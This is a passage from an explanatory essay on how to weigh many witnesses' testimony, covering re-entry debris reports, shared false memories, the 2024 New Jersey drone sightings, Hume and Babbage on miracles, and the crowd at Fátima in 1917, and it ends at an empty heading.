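The three reports of windows have to be weighed together with the detailed reports that don't mention any. Suppose that burning debris leads one witness in ten to report windows, roughly as it did here, and that a real craft with lit windows would lead six in ten to do so. Each report of windows then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a craft, and three independent ones have a ratio of 216. The other 27 detailed reports each have a ratio of 40/90, or 0.44, and including them turns 216 to 1 in favour of a craft into about 15 million to 1 against. The exact figures depend on the assumed rates and on independence, but far fewer than 27 reports without windows would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

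An investigator could easily hear only from the witnesses who thought they had seen a craft. The two longest unprompted reports both described a cigar-shaped craft with a row of lighted windows. Those who recognized a re-entry wrote briefly, and some wrote nothing until somebody asked them. One person did not realize the sight was unusual until the local television news mentioned it. Hartmann called this the "excitedness effect," in which the people most impressed by what they think they saw are the most eager to report it. Giving extra weight to vivid, detailed testimony would have made the errors worse.

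The combined reports were still useful. Hartmann thought that anyone familiar with re-entries would have recognized one from them. Witnesses agreed fairly well on the apparent size of the lights but were often wrong by more than a factor of ten about distance, speed and true size, which they could only infer.

### A false memory that strangers share

The Zond 4 witnesses might have shared some influence that nobody recorded. Experiments with familiar pictures show more clearly that people can independently make the same specific mistake. A false memory that many people share is popularly called the "Mandela effect", after the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Prasad and Bainbridge (2022), in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, tested whether it occurs with well-known images.

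Researchers showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 characters and logos, one correct and two altered. For seven of the 40, people chose one particular wrong version more often than the right one. For example, many chose a Monopoly man with a monocle, although he has never worn one.

In another experiment, 60 people uncovered the correct image bit by bit with a mouse, then chose between it and the popular wrong version. Those who chose wrongly and those who chose correctly had looked at the image in similar ways. IFLScience's *Study finds the Mandela effect is real and incredibly difficult to explain* quotes the paper as finding that people attributed 67% of their wrong answers to remembering the false feature. For similar images that don't produce the effect, the figure was 45%, and people guessed more. Prasad and Bainbridge also asked 50 people to draw the images from memory. Half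 drew the monocle, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was*.

Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* describes a 2024 replication with 389 people. All seven images produced the effect again, and so did an eighth, Tom from *Tom and Jerry*. The replication team also found that the original analysis had used the wrong statistical test. With the right test, the original result for Waldo, from the *Where's Waldo?* books, fell just short of significance, but the effect was clear in the replication's larger sample. The first two columns of figures below follow from the replication's published test results. The last column comes from Prasad and Bainbridge's check of 100 online pictures of each image.

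| Image | False feature | Chose the popular wrong version | Chose the correct version | Online pictures with the false feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-3PO (*Star Wars*) | Two gold legs | 70% | 22% | 24% |
| Curious George | A tail | 70% | 28% | 0% |
| Fruit of the Loom logo | A cornucopia | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| Monopoly man | A monocle | 54% | 43% | 0% |
| Pikachu (*Pokémon*) | Black on the tail | 53% | 25% | Under 5% |

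A majority vote would give the wrong answer for all five images, and a bigger crowd would make that outcome more certain. Wrong pictures in circulation might explain some of the errors about C-3PO, but hardly those about Curious George. Expectation explains the monocle well, since people associate monocles with rich men of a certain era, but it explains the fruit logo less well. Prasad told UChicago News that people could have picked a version with a plate, which they see with fruit far more often than a cornucopia. Prasad and Bainbridge suspect that different images mislead people for different reasons.

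The rate of seven images in 40 doesn't show how often memory fails like this, because the researchers took many of the images from online discussions of false memories. Some participants may have read those discussions. Recalling a cartoon monkey is also different from interpreting a new sight in the sky. But the experiments do refute the common argument that strangers who all report the same odd detail must have either seen it or talked to one another.

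### Five thousand tips

In mid-November 2024, people in New Jersey began reporting mysterious drones near Picatinny Arsenal, an army site in Morris County. A state assemblywoman quoted by Global News said there were between four and 180 reported sightings a night from 18 November. The FBI opened an investigation on 20 November and a tip line on 3 December, because calls about drones were swamping the emergency services.

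By 14 December, people had sent in about 5,000 tips, and sightings had spread to other states. Fewer than 100 of the tips produced leads that the FBI thought worth pursuing, an official said in the White House's *Background press call on the ongoing response to reported drone sightings* (2024). Some of the others may have been too vague to follow up, rather than shown to be mistaken.

In a joint statement quoted in Fox 5 DC's *Drone sightings*, federal agencies attributed the sightings to lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. One of the FBI's main reasons was a map showing that the places with the most sightings matched the approach paths to the three big airports around New York. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those paths cross some of the most crowded land in the country, where any kind of report will be common. A better test would compare reports per resident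 under the flight paths and away from them.

Matching individual sightings to individual aircraft is much more convincing. Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes slides that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) prepared on 17 December 2024. On 26 November, firefighters had warned off a medical helicopter on its way to a car-crash victim because three drones were reportedly hovering nearby. Flight records showed three commercial aircraft flying almost straight towards the people on the ground. In another case, police received a report of a drone spraying grey mist. The TSA identified it with high confidence as a small propeller plane whose wingtips were leaving trails of condensation.

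An approaching airliner seems to hover because its position in the sky barely changes. If it is 20 km away and 900 metres up, flying level towards the viewer at 100 metres a second, it rises only about one degree in the sky over the next minute. If it were crossing the view at the same distance and speed, it would move about 17 degrees.

The government's later explanation was less specific. AVweb's *White House Addresses NJ Drone ‘Mystery’* reports that in January 2025 the new White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Federal Aviation Administration had authorized the drones "for research and various other reasons", and that hobbyists had added to them. She named no operator. Her statement also seems to conflict with the FBI's statement a month earlier that it had found no evidence of large-scale drone activity. The War Zone's *FBI’s New Jersey Drone Scare Investigation Has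 No Suspects* reports that the FBI had no suspects and had recovered no drones, and that sightings had fallen sharply.

### Nine thousand honest mistakes

About nine million people live in New Jersey. If one in a thousand of them mistakes an ordinary light for something unusual during a month of watching the sky, and all of them report it, the authorities will receive 9,000 sincere but false reports. Only one resident in 1,800 has to make that mistake to produce 5,000 reports, so a total that large doesn't require witnesses who are lying, drunk or especially gullible.

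The count leaves out the other 8,991,000 residents. Someone who looks up and recognizes an airliner has no reason to call the FBI. Earthquake reports are subject to a weaker form of this selection, where people who felt nothing are missing but those who reply usually did feel an earthquake. A drone tip line collects reports from people who believe they have seen a drone, so it could receive many on a night when no drones were flying.

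The number of false reports also depends on the news. The table uses invented figures for a single evening on which the same aircraft fly over the state.

| | Before the story breaks | At the height of the scare |
|---|---|---|
| People who look at the sky | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| Share who misread an ordinary light | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People who misread one | 90 | 9,000 |
| Share of those who report it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
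| **False reports** | **9** | **1,800** |

Reports rise 200-fold without any change in the sky. If real drones prompted another 50 reports that evening, nobody could pick those 50 out of the total. To learn anything from the count, an analyst would need to know how many people were looking and how often they misread ordinary lights, and both numbers change from one evening to the next. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because the drones may have left or people may have lost interest.

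Official reactions can also add to the count. The FBI's appeal for information told residents that there was something to look for. *Are New Jersey's Mysterious Drones Really Back?* (Drachman, 2026) cites an hour-long runway closure at Stewart airport in New York State as an argument that the drones were more than imagination. But an airport may close its runways because someone reports a drone, and treating the closure as separate evidence would then count the same report twice.

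### What the police saw

Many of the witnesses were police officers. The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down New Jersey Drones* publishes extracts from their reports. An officer in Clinton Township who knew the local air traffic reported at least 20 drones at once, some hovering and some in formations of four. An FBI agent came out and confirmed that the lights matched the descriptions from around the state. This suggested that the officer was seeing what other people were calling drones, but it couldn't show that any of them had identified the lights correctly.

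The officers also had a common cue. On 19 November, the police chief in Watchung told officers that the drones were far bigger than hobby models and might be "military grade". An officer who expects a car-sized drone can easily think they see one, because at night it is hard to tell a small object nearby from a large one far away. Two lights two metres apart on a drone 120 metres away look about as far apart as the wingtip lights of an airliner with a 35-metre wingspan two kilometres away. One patrolman reported about ten large triangular drones with white strobes and red and green wingtip lights, the same lights that aeroplanes carry.

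Some officials treated a lack of evidence as a sign of drones. Staff in the tower at Essex County Airport saw four drones that didn't show up on their radar, and concluded that the drones were jamming it. Radar can't test whether a drone is present if both an echo and a blank screen count as confirmation. In mid-December, a county counterterrorism coordinator noted that green lasers had been hitting airliners and that the drones reportedly had green lights. Within days, the FBI and state police urged residents to stop pointing lasers at aircraft. At least some of the lasers may have come from people aiming at what they took for drones.

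Other reports are harder to dismiss. On 3 December, controllers at Trenton-Mercer Airport saw several unidentified objects on radar, three or four of them at 600 feet, and one controller also saw drones from the tower. The fastest moved at 150 knots, about 170 miles an hour. These were "primary" targets, meaning that the radar received an echo but no identifying signal, so the record doesn't establish what they were. But it conflicts with the statement by a Homeland Security official, eleven days later, that no electronic detections had confirmed the visual reports. The TSA's explanation of the helicopter incident, three airliners approaching in line, is also incomplete. It doesn't by itself explain why police wrote that three or four drones seemed to follow the helicopter when it flew off to land elsewhere.

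### Which reports were of real drones

Drones certainly flew over New Jersey. Americans had registered about a million of them, and most are legal to fly at night. A report of a drone may therefore be correct without being evidence of anything mysterious. The military also confirmed sightings in December over Picatinny Arsenal and a naval weapons station. Trained security staff made these sightings, but only by eye, and nobody traced the operators.

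Better evidence comes from sources that human expectations can't influence. Wreckage is the best of these. A radar track gives an object's position and speed. A sharp photograph can show rotors, and one that includes a landmark and an exact time can be checked against flight records. Simultaneous bearings from two places give the distance, as they do for fireballs, and the distance would distinguish a drone over the next field from an airliner 20 km away.

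A large number of potential witnesses can also make a lack of evidence more significant. About 23 million people lived where they could have seen the Zond 4 debris, and the Air Force received one report for every 295,000 of them. Hartmann used rates like this to ask what would follow if 2% of all American UFO reports over 20 years had involved extraordinary craft. By a rough estimate, everyone in the country would have had such a craft above their horizon once, for about 40 seconds, and Hartmann found it hard to believe that the craft would have left so little physical evidence. The estimates behind this ranged from 20 million people to two billion, so only the general argument is of much use. It is stronger for New Jersey, where nearly everyone carried a camera.

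Europe had a similar wave of sightings, with stronger reasons to suspect a hostile state. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) reports on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, that mapped 144 suspected sightings between 2024 and 2026. They peaked in late 2025 and led several airports to close. Germany recorded more than 1,000 suspicious sightings in 2025. Only a few countries have confirmed any, and only Sweden has directly blamed Russia, over a military drone that flew from a Russian ship towards a French aircraft carrier. Unlike most of the other sightings, that one has a known launch point.

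The institute thinks Russia very probably launched drones from its "shadow fleet", ships of unclear ownership that help it evade sanctions, partly because such ships were near several of the sightings. Their presence is weak evidence if they are usually nearby anyway. For example, if one is within range of the Danish coast on 80% of nights, finding one there on the night of a sighting has a likelihood ratio of at most 100/80, or 1.25.

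Official confirmations are also sometimes revised. Denmark's military confirmed drones in the country's airspace in September and October 2025. Euronews' *Danish military admits flaws in report about 2025 drone incursions* (2026) says that a year later the military revised its report on the incident at Skrydstrup air base and admitted that its account might have been mistaken. Foreign drones do enter Europe, however. droneincidents.eu's *Europe Foreign Drone Events* (2026), an anonymous register that leaves out ordinary sightings, lists 118 incursions, crashes, shoot-downs and finds of wreckage in ten EU countries between January and early October 2026, though several records may concern the same drone.

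In late November 2026, people in Morris County began reporting drones again. Drachman mentions a resident who might see two to ten on an average evening, while other people online insist that some are planes and helicopters. Because the sightings are so regular, the two sides could settle much of the argument in a week by recording the time and direction of every light and comparing the list with the positions that aircraft broadcast.

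## Hume and Babbage: how many witnesses an improbable event needs

Drones are common, so it takes little testimony to make a drone sighting believable. But some witnesses report things that nobody has ever reliably observed, such as a dead person coming back to life. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether any number of witnesses could make such an event probable. They mostly discuss miracles, but the arithmetic is the same for any event with a tiny prior probability.

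### Hume's argument

The best-known case against believing such reports comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). The argument has five steps:

1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence".
2. Testimony is no exception. We trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts.
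3. When a witness reports something unusual, our experience of witnesses favours the report and our experience of nature counts against it. We have to subtract the weaker from the stronger.
4. A miracle breaks a law of nature, and we call something a law only when experience of it has been uniform. The evidence against a miracle is therefore as strong as evidence from experience can be.
5. So testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

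In the rest of the essay, Hume argues that no reported miracle has met this standard. He thought that none had enough educated and honest witnesses with a reputation to lose. He also thought that people enjoy wonders too much to be careful about them, and compared miracle stories to the rumours of marriage that spread through a village when two young people have met only twice.

The fifth step may be trivial. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher John Earman takes it to mean that testimony makes a miracle credible only if the miracle is more likely than not given the testimony. He calls this an unhelpful tautology.

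In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) finds a more useful rule in Hume's essay. On Millican's reading, Hume wants us to judge separately how often a given kind of witness is wrong and how rare the event is, then compare the two. The rule works for a medical test with only two possible results. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million and the test is wrong one time in a thousand. False positives will outnumber true ones by about a thousand to one, so a positive result doesn't establish that the patient has the disease. Millican credits Hume with recognizing what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how rare something is. But the rule fails when a witness can be wrong in many different ways.

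### Price's lottery

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, made this objection in *Four Dissertations*, part of which Earman reprints. Price pointed out that people constantly and rightly accept very improbable things on ordinary testimony. If a newspaper that is right two times in three reports nine unusual events, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets, six of the reports will be true. It would therefore be absurd to reject all nine because such events are rarer than newspaper errors.

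Suppose a witness who misreports one draw in ten says that ticket 79 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. The report is 90% likely to be true, but we would reject it under the rule that Millican describes, because an error (1 in 10) is far more common than a win for ticket 79 (1 in 1,000). If ticket 79 didn't win, the witness had a 10% chance of making a mistake and could have named any of 999 wrong numbers, so the chance of wrongly naming 79 was only about 1 in 10,000. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into 9 to 1.

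Price went too far in concluding that improbability never weakens an honest report. He thought that a witness who is wrong one time in ten would be no less believable when reporting that someone had drawn the only black ball from a heap of a hundred. But in 1,000 such draws, the black ball comes up about 10 times and the witness reports it 9 times. A white ball comes up 990 times and the witness is wrong 99 times, and each of these errors is a report of a black ball because black is the only other color. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball are therefore true, or about 8%.

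Earman says that whether a miracle is more like the lottery ticket or the black ball depends on the details of the case. Much depends on whether anything draws witnesses towards that particular false report. The French mathematician Laplace noted that a witness who had bet on ticket 79 would be less believable when reporting that it had been drawn. Price likewise observed that people would hesitate to believe a report that number 1 had come up first in a lottery, but not a report that number 1500 had, because number 1 makes a better story. The dead returning makes an even better story, and people have often told it falsely, so such reports are more like the black ball.

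Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, sides with Price for a different reason. We know most of what Hume calls uniform experience only because other people have told us about it. If vast numbers of witnesses agree about ordinary events, witnesses must be very reliable, and Palonen extends that reliability to the one who reports something extraordinary. In this model, a single report of the uncommon event makes it about 50% probable, no matter how many reports there are of the common event.

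This assumes that people are no more likely to err when they report something extraordinary. Palonen also adds past reports of the extraordinary event that are known to be false. Three such reports lower the probability to about 20%, and Palonen concludes that Hume's appeal to past frauds has little force. But when there are very many ordinary reports, the model gives a probability of about 1/(k + 2) after k known false reports. A thousand false reports would therefore lower it to about one in a thousand, which is much closer to Hume's position.

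### Babbage's witnesses

Belief in an improbable event is hardest to defend when there is only one witness. In *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (second edition, 1838), Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, considered the case of several witnesses. He accepted Hume's standard but denied that testimony could never meet it.

In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, Babbage imagined witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and have no connection with one another. In 10,000 cases, two of them will both be right 9,801 times, disagree 198 times and both be wrong once. Each further witness makes a unanimous error 100 times rarer, so six will all be wrong only once in a trillion cases. Babbage put the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to 1, so he concluded that a unanimous error by the six was five times as improbable as the miracle.

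Bayes' rule gives nearly the same answer. Each witness has a likelihood ratio of 99 to 1, so six together have 99⁶ to 1, or about 941 billion to 1. That turns odds of 200 billion to 1 against the miracle into 4.7 to 1 in favour, a probability of 82%. With a prior of one in a trillion, six witnesses bring the odds to 0.94 to 1, just short of even, and a seventh brings them to about 93 to 1 in favour.

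The table shows how many independent witnesses, all agreeing, would make an event more likely than not. The last column uses Earman's example of a prior for a miracle.

| Likelihood ratio of each witness | Prior of one in a million | One in 10¹² | One in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35 | 69 | 114 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 67 |
| 9 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| 99 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

These numbers are small because likelihood ratios multiply. An event a million times less probable needs only three more witnesses of Babbage's quality.

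In an appendix, Note E, Babbage calculated the prior from experience. If m people have died and none has returned, he took the chance that the next one will return to be 1/(m + 2). If m is a trillion, 25 witnesses would be enough if each told one falsehood for every ten truths, and 13 if each told one for every hundred. These totals are higher than the table's because Babbage used a much stricter standard here, requiring the chance that the report is false, after the testimony, to be smaller than the chance of the miracle before it. About half as many witnesses would make the miracle more likely than not.

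The Royal Society published a less sound early method for combining witnesses in an anonymous essay in 1699. If each witness gives a claim a probability of a, the essay's formula gives it a probability of 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ after n witnesses. Seven witnesses who each leave a claim at 10% would then jointly make it 52% probable. The formula is wrong because it ignores the prior, which is the claim's probability before anyone testifies. If the prior was 50%, each witness has lowered the probability to 10%, and seven independent reports should leave the claim with odds of nearly five million to 1 against.

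Earman shows that witnesses can be less reliable than Babbage required. They only have to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't, even if they aren't right more often than wrong. Suppose excitable witnesses would report a miracle 90% of the time if it occurred and 60% of the time if it didn't. Each report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but 69 of them could still raise a prior probability of one in a trillion to more than one half. If the two percentages were equal, the number of witnesses would make no difference, and if the second were higher, each report would count against the miracle.

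Holder (1998), in *Hume on miracles*, likewise finds that testimonies can meet Hume's standard together even if each is too weak to meet it alone. Holder and Earman both extend the argument to reports of different miracles. If ten unrelated miracles each have a 1% chance of having happened, given the report of each, the chance that at least one happened is nearly 10%. That calculation also assumes the reports are independent, which is doubtful if all ten come from people who expect miracles.

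*Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* credits Holder and Earman with showing that testimony can in principle overcome any prior probability above zero. The mathematics supports this for independent witnesses. Babbage acknowledged this condition, writing that his calculation treats collusion as "by hypothesis, out of the question". He added that nobody had yet collected the facts needed to calculate how likely collusion was.

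### The ceiling on a crowd

Witnesses don't need to collude to make the same mistake, since a common cue is enough. Suppose that, if the event didn't happen, there is a probability c that such a cue leads every witness to report it anyway. If there is no cue, each witness makes the false report independently with probability q. The chance that all n witnesses report an event that didn't happen is then

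c + (1 − c)qⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but c stays the same. The chance that they all report the event if it did happen can't be more than 1. The likelihood ratio of their combined testimony is therefore at most

1 / [c + (1 − c)qⁿ]

which is always less than **1/c**.

Let c be one in a million. The next table gives the odds for Babbage's witnesses and an event with a prior of one in a trillion.

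| Witnesses, all agreeing | Fully independent | One-in-a-million chance of a common cue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 million to 1 against | 103 million to 1 against |
| 3 | 1 million to 1 against | 2.1 million to 1 against |
| 4 | 10,000 to 1 against | 1.1 million to 1 against |
| 6 | 1.06 to 1 against | 1.1 million to 1 against |
| 7 | 93 to 1 in favour | 1.1 million to 1 against |

The cue hardly matters with two witnesses, but it means that testimony after the fourth witness adds nothing. The odds can't get better than a million to 1 against the event, whether there are seven witnesses or the tens of thousands who gathered at Fátima in 1917. Dietrich and List found the same limit for juries, and a rare hidden bias had a similar effect in the lineup model applied to Adolf Beck.

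The ceiling suggests a better version of Hume's rule. A crowd can make an event more likely than not only if the event was more probable beforehand than a cue capable of fooling the whole crowd. Hume seems to compare the event's probability with a single witness's error rate, which is too strict when witnesses are independent, while Babbage compares it with the chance that all the witnesses err independently, which is too lenient when they share a cue.

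This also makes sense of two of Hume's examples, which Earman discusses. Hume would accept that the whole earth had been dark for eight days in 1600 if authors in all languages agreed on it and travellers found the same tradition everywhere. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died and returned a month later, even if her doctors, the court and Parliament all said so. He would sooner suspect "the knavery and folly of men". A single plot could involve an entire court, but hardly anything could mislead every nation at once, though Hume himself doesn't explain the difference in terms of common cues.

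The same ceiling doesn't apply to witnesses whom the cue couldn't have reached. If two crowds each have a one-in-a-million chance of being fooled, and no single cause could fool both, their combined testimony can have a likelihood ratio of up to a trillion, enough to bring an event with a prior of one in a trillion to even odds. A second crowd in another country, a photograph or a seismometer can therefore add far more than another million people in the first crowd.

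Earman accepts the arithmetic of independent witnesses but says that even hundreds of millions of reports of alien abductions wouldn't convince him, though pieces of a flying saucer might. The extreme improbability of abductions doesn't justify this by itself, because enough independent witnesses would overcome any prior probability above zero. Earman instead doubts that the witnesses are independent, since people who describe similar captors may have watched the same television programmes. He adds that isolating the witnesses from one another and from the media might not be enough, because human brains may be "hard wired" to produce such experiences. He also suspects that a collective hysteria like that at faith-healing meetings can make witnesses worthless, but regards this as a personal opinion that needs empirical research.

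### Choosing a value for c

The conclusion now depends on c, which is very hard to measure. The obvious method is to count how often comparable crowds have agreed on something false. But even if none of N crowds has done so, the true rate could still be as high as 3/N, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Showing that c is below one in a million would therefore take about three million comparable crowds without a failure, and showing one in a trillion would take about three trillion.

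Babbage estimated the chance of a resurrection as 1/(m + 2) after m deaths without one. By the same rule, the chance that a crowd will share a false report is 1/(N + 2) after N crowds that did not. People have observed far fewer crowds than deaths, so by Babbage's own method a shared error is more probable than a resurrection. The testimony of a crowd whose members might share an error therefore cannot establish that a resurrection happened.

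A believer can fairly reply that both numbers depend on which cases we count as comparable. The person said to have risen may not be a typical case among a trillion deaths, and the crowd may not be a typical crowd. Earman makes the second point about religious witnesses. Enthusiasts in general may often have been deceived about miracles, but people who think faith doesn't need miracles, and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record, may rarely have been deceived. A narrower comparison group is more relevant but leaves fewer cases to count.

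This freedom makes it easy to reach whatever answer one wants. For an event with a prior of one in a trillion, setting c at one in a million keeps the probability below one in a million however large the crowd, while setting c at one in 10¹⁴ lets it rise to 99%. Both values might sound cautious to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

One precaution is to choose c, the chance of a shared error, before looking at the disputed case, using what is known about similar crowds and cues. Both c and the prior should also refer to the same occasion. Comparing the chance that some crowd somewhere will be fooled this century with the chance of a miracle on one particular afternoon would bias the result against the miracle. Where the evidence allows a wide range of values for c, the analysis should report the result for the whole range.

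It also helps to test the chosen value of c on surprising reports that turned out to be true. Price mentions a king of Siam who refused to believe that water turns solid in cold countries. Hume thought that an Indian prince who doubted the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", but expected strong testimony to change the prince's mind. A value of c is too high if it would have ruled out ice no matter how many travellers from different countries described it.

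### When unreliable witnesses agree

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that if several unreliable people independently tell the same detailed story, their agreement can make the story highly probable, even though each report alone would carry little weight.

Suppose two people see a car speed away, and each has only a 10% chance of having read the three digits on its number plate. A witness who didn't read them guesses at random from the 1,000 possible numbers. If one witness says 417, there is about a 10% chance that this is right. If the other independently says 417 too, the chance rises to 93%, and if a third independent witness agrees, to 99.9%. Two people who were guessing would rarely pick the same number, so the most likely explanation is that both read the plate.

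The improbability of 417 counts against the claim once, through its prior of one in a thousand, but against a shared mistake once for each witness, because each witness would have had to guess 417. With one witness, the two effects roughly cancel, as they did in Price's lottery. With two or more, agreement on an unlikely detail makes the claim more credible than agreement on a likely one would.

A report of an expected detail is much weaker evidence. Suppose the same witnesses also report the car's colour, with the same 10% chance of having seen it, and that half of all guessers would say white. A report of a white car then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. Two such reports have a ratio of about 1.5, compared with more than 12,000 for two reports of 417.

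If the second witness in the example copied the first, the probability stays at 10%. If neither could have seen the plate, it stays at one in a thousand, even if a hundred people happen to name the same number. The philosopher Erik Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement raises probability only when the reports are independent and each has some credibility of its own. These requirements matter beyond the courtroom because some philosophers had hoped to justify all our beliefs by how well they fit together, without first assuming that any of them deserves trust.

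In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study witnesses much like those in the example. Each witness is either reliable or no better than a random device, and the listener doesn't know which. Agreement therefore changes how much the listener should trust the witnesses as well as their story. When the second witness in the example also says 417, the chance that the first one really read the plate rises from 10% to 92%. Bovens and Hartmann, like Olsson, also prove that no general measure of how well a set of reports fits together can guarantee that a better-fitting set is more probable, even with everything else equal. The probability also depends on how likely the story was to begin with and how reliable the witnesses are.

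Agreement on a detail is strong evidence only if witnesses are unlikely to report that detail by mistake. Even a strange detail can be a common mistake. Many people falsely remember the Monopoly man wearing a monocle, so their agreement is almost no evidence that he has one. An investigator can test for this by asking people who weren't there to guess the detail. If one in five of them gave the same answer as the witnesses, each report in the number-plate example would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of 112.

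## Fátima, 1917: tens of thousands of witnesses to one event

Tens of thousands of people gathered near Fátima, in central Portugal, on 13 October 1917, and nearly everyone who left an account described something like the sun turning pale, changing colour and spinning. Few people would guess that a crowd had seen this, so, as with the number plate, the witnesses' agreement should be powerful evidence unless something could have led the whole crowd into the same mistake.

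In May 1917, Lúcia dos Santos, a ten-year-old shepherd, said that a luminous woman had appeared to her and two younger cousins. Evan Harkness-Murphy describes what followed in Your Magpie's *Your Lady of Fatima*. The Lady told Lúcia to return to the same spot every month, and about 50 people went with the children in June. In July, Lúcia told a crowd of thousands that the Lady would perform a miracle in three months that would "convert all". In September, the parish priest estimated the crowd at 25,000 to 32,000. The crowds heard Lúcia's half of the conversations, but only the children reported seeing the Lady.

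It was raining on 13 October. Lúcia spoke to the Lady as before, then called to the crowd to look at the sun, and the clouds opened. Most witnesses described a pale disc that didn't hurt their eyes. The journalist Avelino de Almeida compared it to a "dull, silver plate". Many saw it spin like a firework wheel and then seem to fall towards them. José Garrett, who gave one of the most detailed accounts, said everything around him turned the purple of amethyst and later the yellow of old apricots. After some minutes the sun looked normal again.

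A few people reported much more. One witness stood near a couple with binoculars who said they could see a ladder beside the sun, with Saint Joseph and the Child Jesus. Lúcia had said in August that both figures would have come if the authorities hadn't detained her that month, so some of the crowd may have been hoping to see them.

### Who testified, and who saw nothing

Estimates of the crowd run from about 50,000 to 100,000, but only a few hundred of these people left a record. Astral Codex Ten's *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?* puts the surviving accounts at a hundred or more, including two or three from people who saw nothing. The main collection belongs to the shrine at Fátima and contains testimony from 1917 to 1930, according to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Documentacao Critica de Fatima*. John Haffert interviewed about 200 witnesses decades after the event, and all but two said they had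 seen the miracle.

People who looked in the right place and saw nothing are especially informative. Izabel Brandão de Melo, a believer, strained to see what was delighting everyone around her and couldn't. Suppose that one onlooker in 1,000 would miss a real light in the sky, and that one in ten would be immune to an illusion. One person who saw nothing then gives a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of an illusion, which offsets the testimony of about 44 people who saw something. Under these assumptions, Haffert's witnesses, 198 who saw something and 2 who didn't, would still favour a real light if they were a random sample of the crowd.

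The 200 were not a random sample of the crowd. Haffert was looking for witnesses to a famous miracle, and people who had seen nothing had little reason to come forward, just as New Jersey residents who recognized an airliner had little reason to report it. If people who saw the miracle were eleven times as likely to end up among the 200 as people who didn't, a tenth of the crowd could have seen nothing.

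Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, doubts that this selection was very strong. The diocese asked people who had seen nothing to come forward, and Portugal's anticlerical newspapers would gladly have printed their accounts. Alexander concludes that at least 90% of the crowd saw the effect. That estimate seems reasonable, but it is as consistent with a powerful illusion as with a miracle.

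### Fifty witnesses and 50,000

The recent argument about Fátima began in 2025, when Ethan Muse, who believes Catholicism can be proved true, published a case for the miracle. Harkness-Murphy replied, and Alexander then wrote a series of long posts. Alexander didn't believe in the miracle, but the number of witnesses troubled him. The commentator Richard Hanania found the evidence weak and thought Alexander was giving too much weight to the number of witnesses.

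In a comment on Hanania's article, Alexander explained how he thought having many witnesses helps, using the example of fifty people who say they saw you stab a man in broad daylight. A single witness might be a liar, have a grudge against you or be easily manipulated. Fifty witnesses are unlikely to share such peculiarities, so we have to accept that an average person in the same place would also have said that you did it.

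Even if fifty witnesses say they saw you stab a man, your identical twin might have done it, and the twin would fool 50,000 witnesses as easily as fifty. Going from one witness to fifty removes explanations that depend on unusual witnesses, but going from fifty to 50,000 does little more. At Fátima, the first fifty accounts are enough to show that an ordinary person in that field would probably have reported a strange sun. The other tens of thousands of people barely help to decide between a miracle and an illusion that affects nearly everyone, because either would lead most of the crowd to report the same thing.

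Alexander allows that a huge crowd might do slightly better, because it could include someone with an exceptional talent for telling twins apart. If one person in 10,000 has this talent, a group of fifty has a 0.5% chance of including one, while a crowd of 70,000 should include about seven. But one of the seven would also have to speak up and have their account written down. With only a few hundred accounts from Fátima, the chance that any came from one of the seven is about 3%, unless talented observers were unusually likely to testify.

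### Muse's other evidence

Muse's case rests on more than the number of witnesses. He has defended it in his newsletter, Motiva Credibilitatis, and in a debate with Dustin Crummett, introduced in *A Clash of Titans* on Bentham's Newsletter.

He argues that a freak of the weather is an unlikely explanation because Lúcia named the day three months ahead. But she didn't say what would happen, so many different events would have counted as the miracle. An illusion that needs only the right kind of thin cloud is also much less of a coincidence than a unique event. Alexander guesses that such cloud appears once every few days to few weeks. If it appears on one day in 14, the successful prediction favours a miracle over the illusion by about 14 to 1. That ratio should be reduced to account for all the promised miracles that never happened, which nobody has counted. The prediction would also have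 helped to cause an illusion, since it gathered a crowd that was ready to stare at the sun.

Harkness-Murphy doubts that the visions were independent of Lúcia's imagination. When officials detained the children in August, nobody saw the Lady at the usual place. The children said they saw her a few days later, about a mile away. Muse says that the children's descriptions of her matched even when they were questioned separately. But the parish priest recorded that Lúcia once turned to her cousin Jacinta during an interview to ask whether the Lady had been wearing socks.

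Muse also stresses how well the accounts of the sun agree. People in different parts of the field described the same spinning, three falls towards the earth and a sudden end, whereas people who stare at the sun on their own report more varied effects. But Harkness-Murphy notes that some witnesses don't mention spinning and others don't mention coloured light. One witness said it lasted five minutes at most, and another said eight or ten. The witnesses could also hear one another's shouts, and many gave their accounts after weeks or years of conversation and newspaper stories.

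### Witnesses miles away

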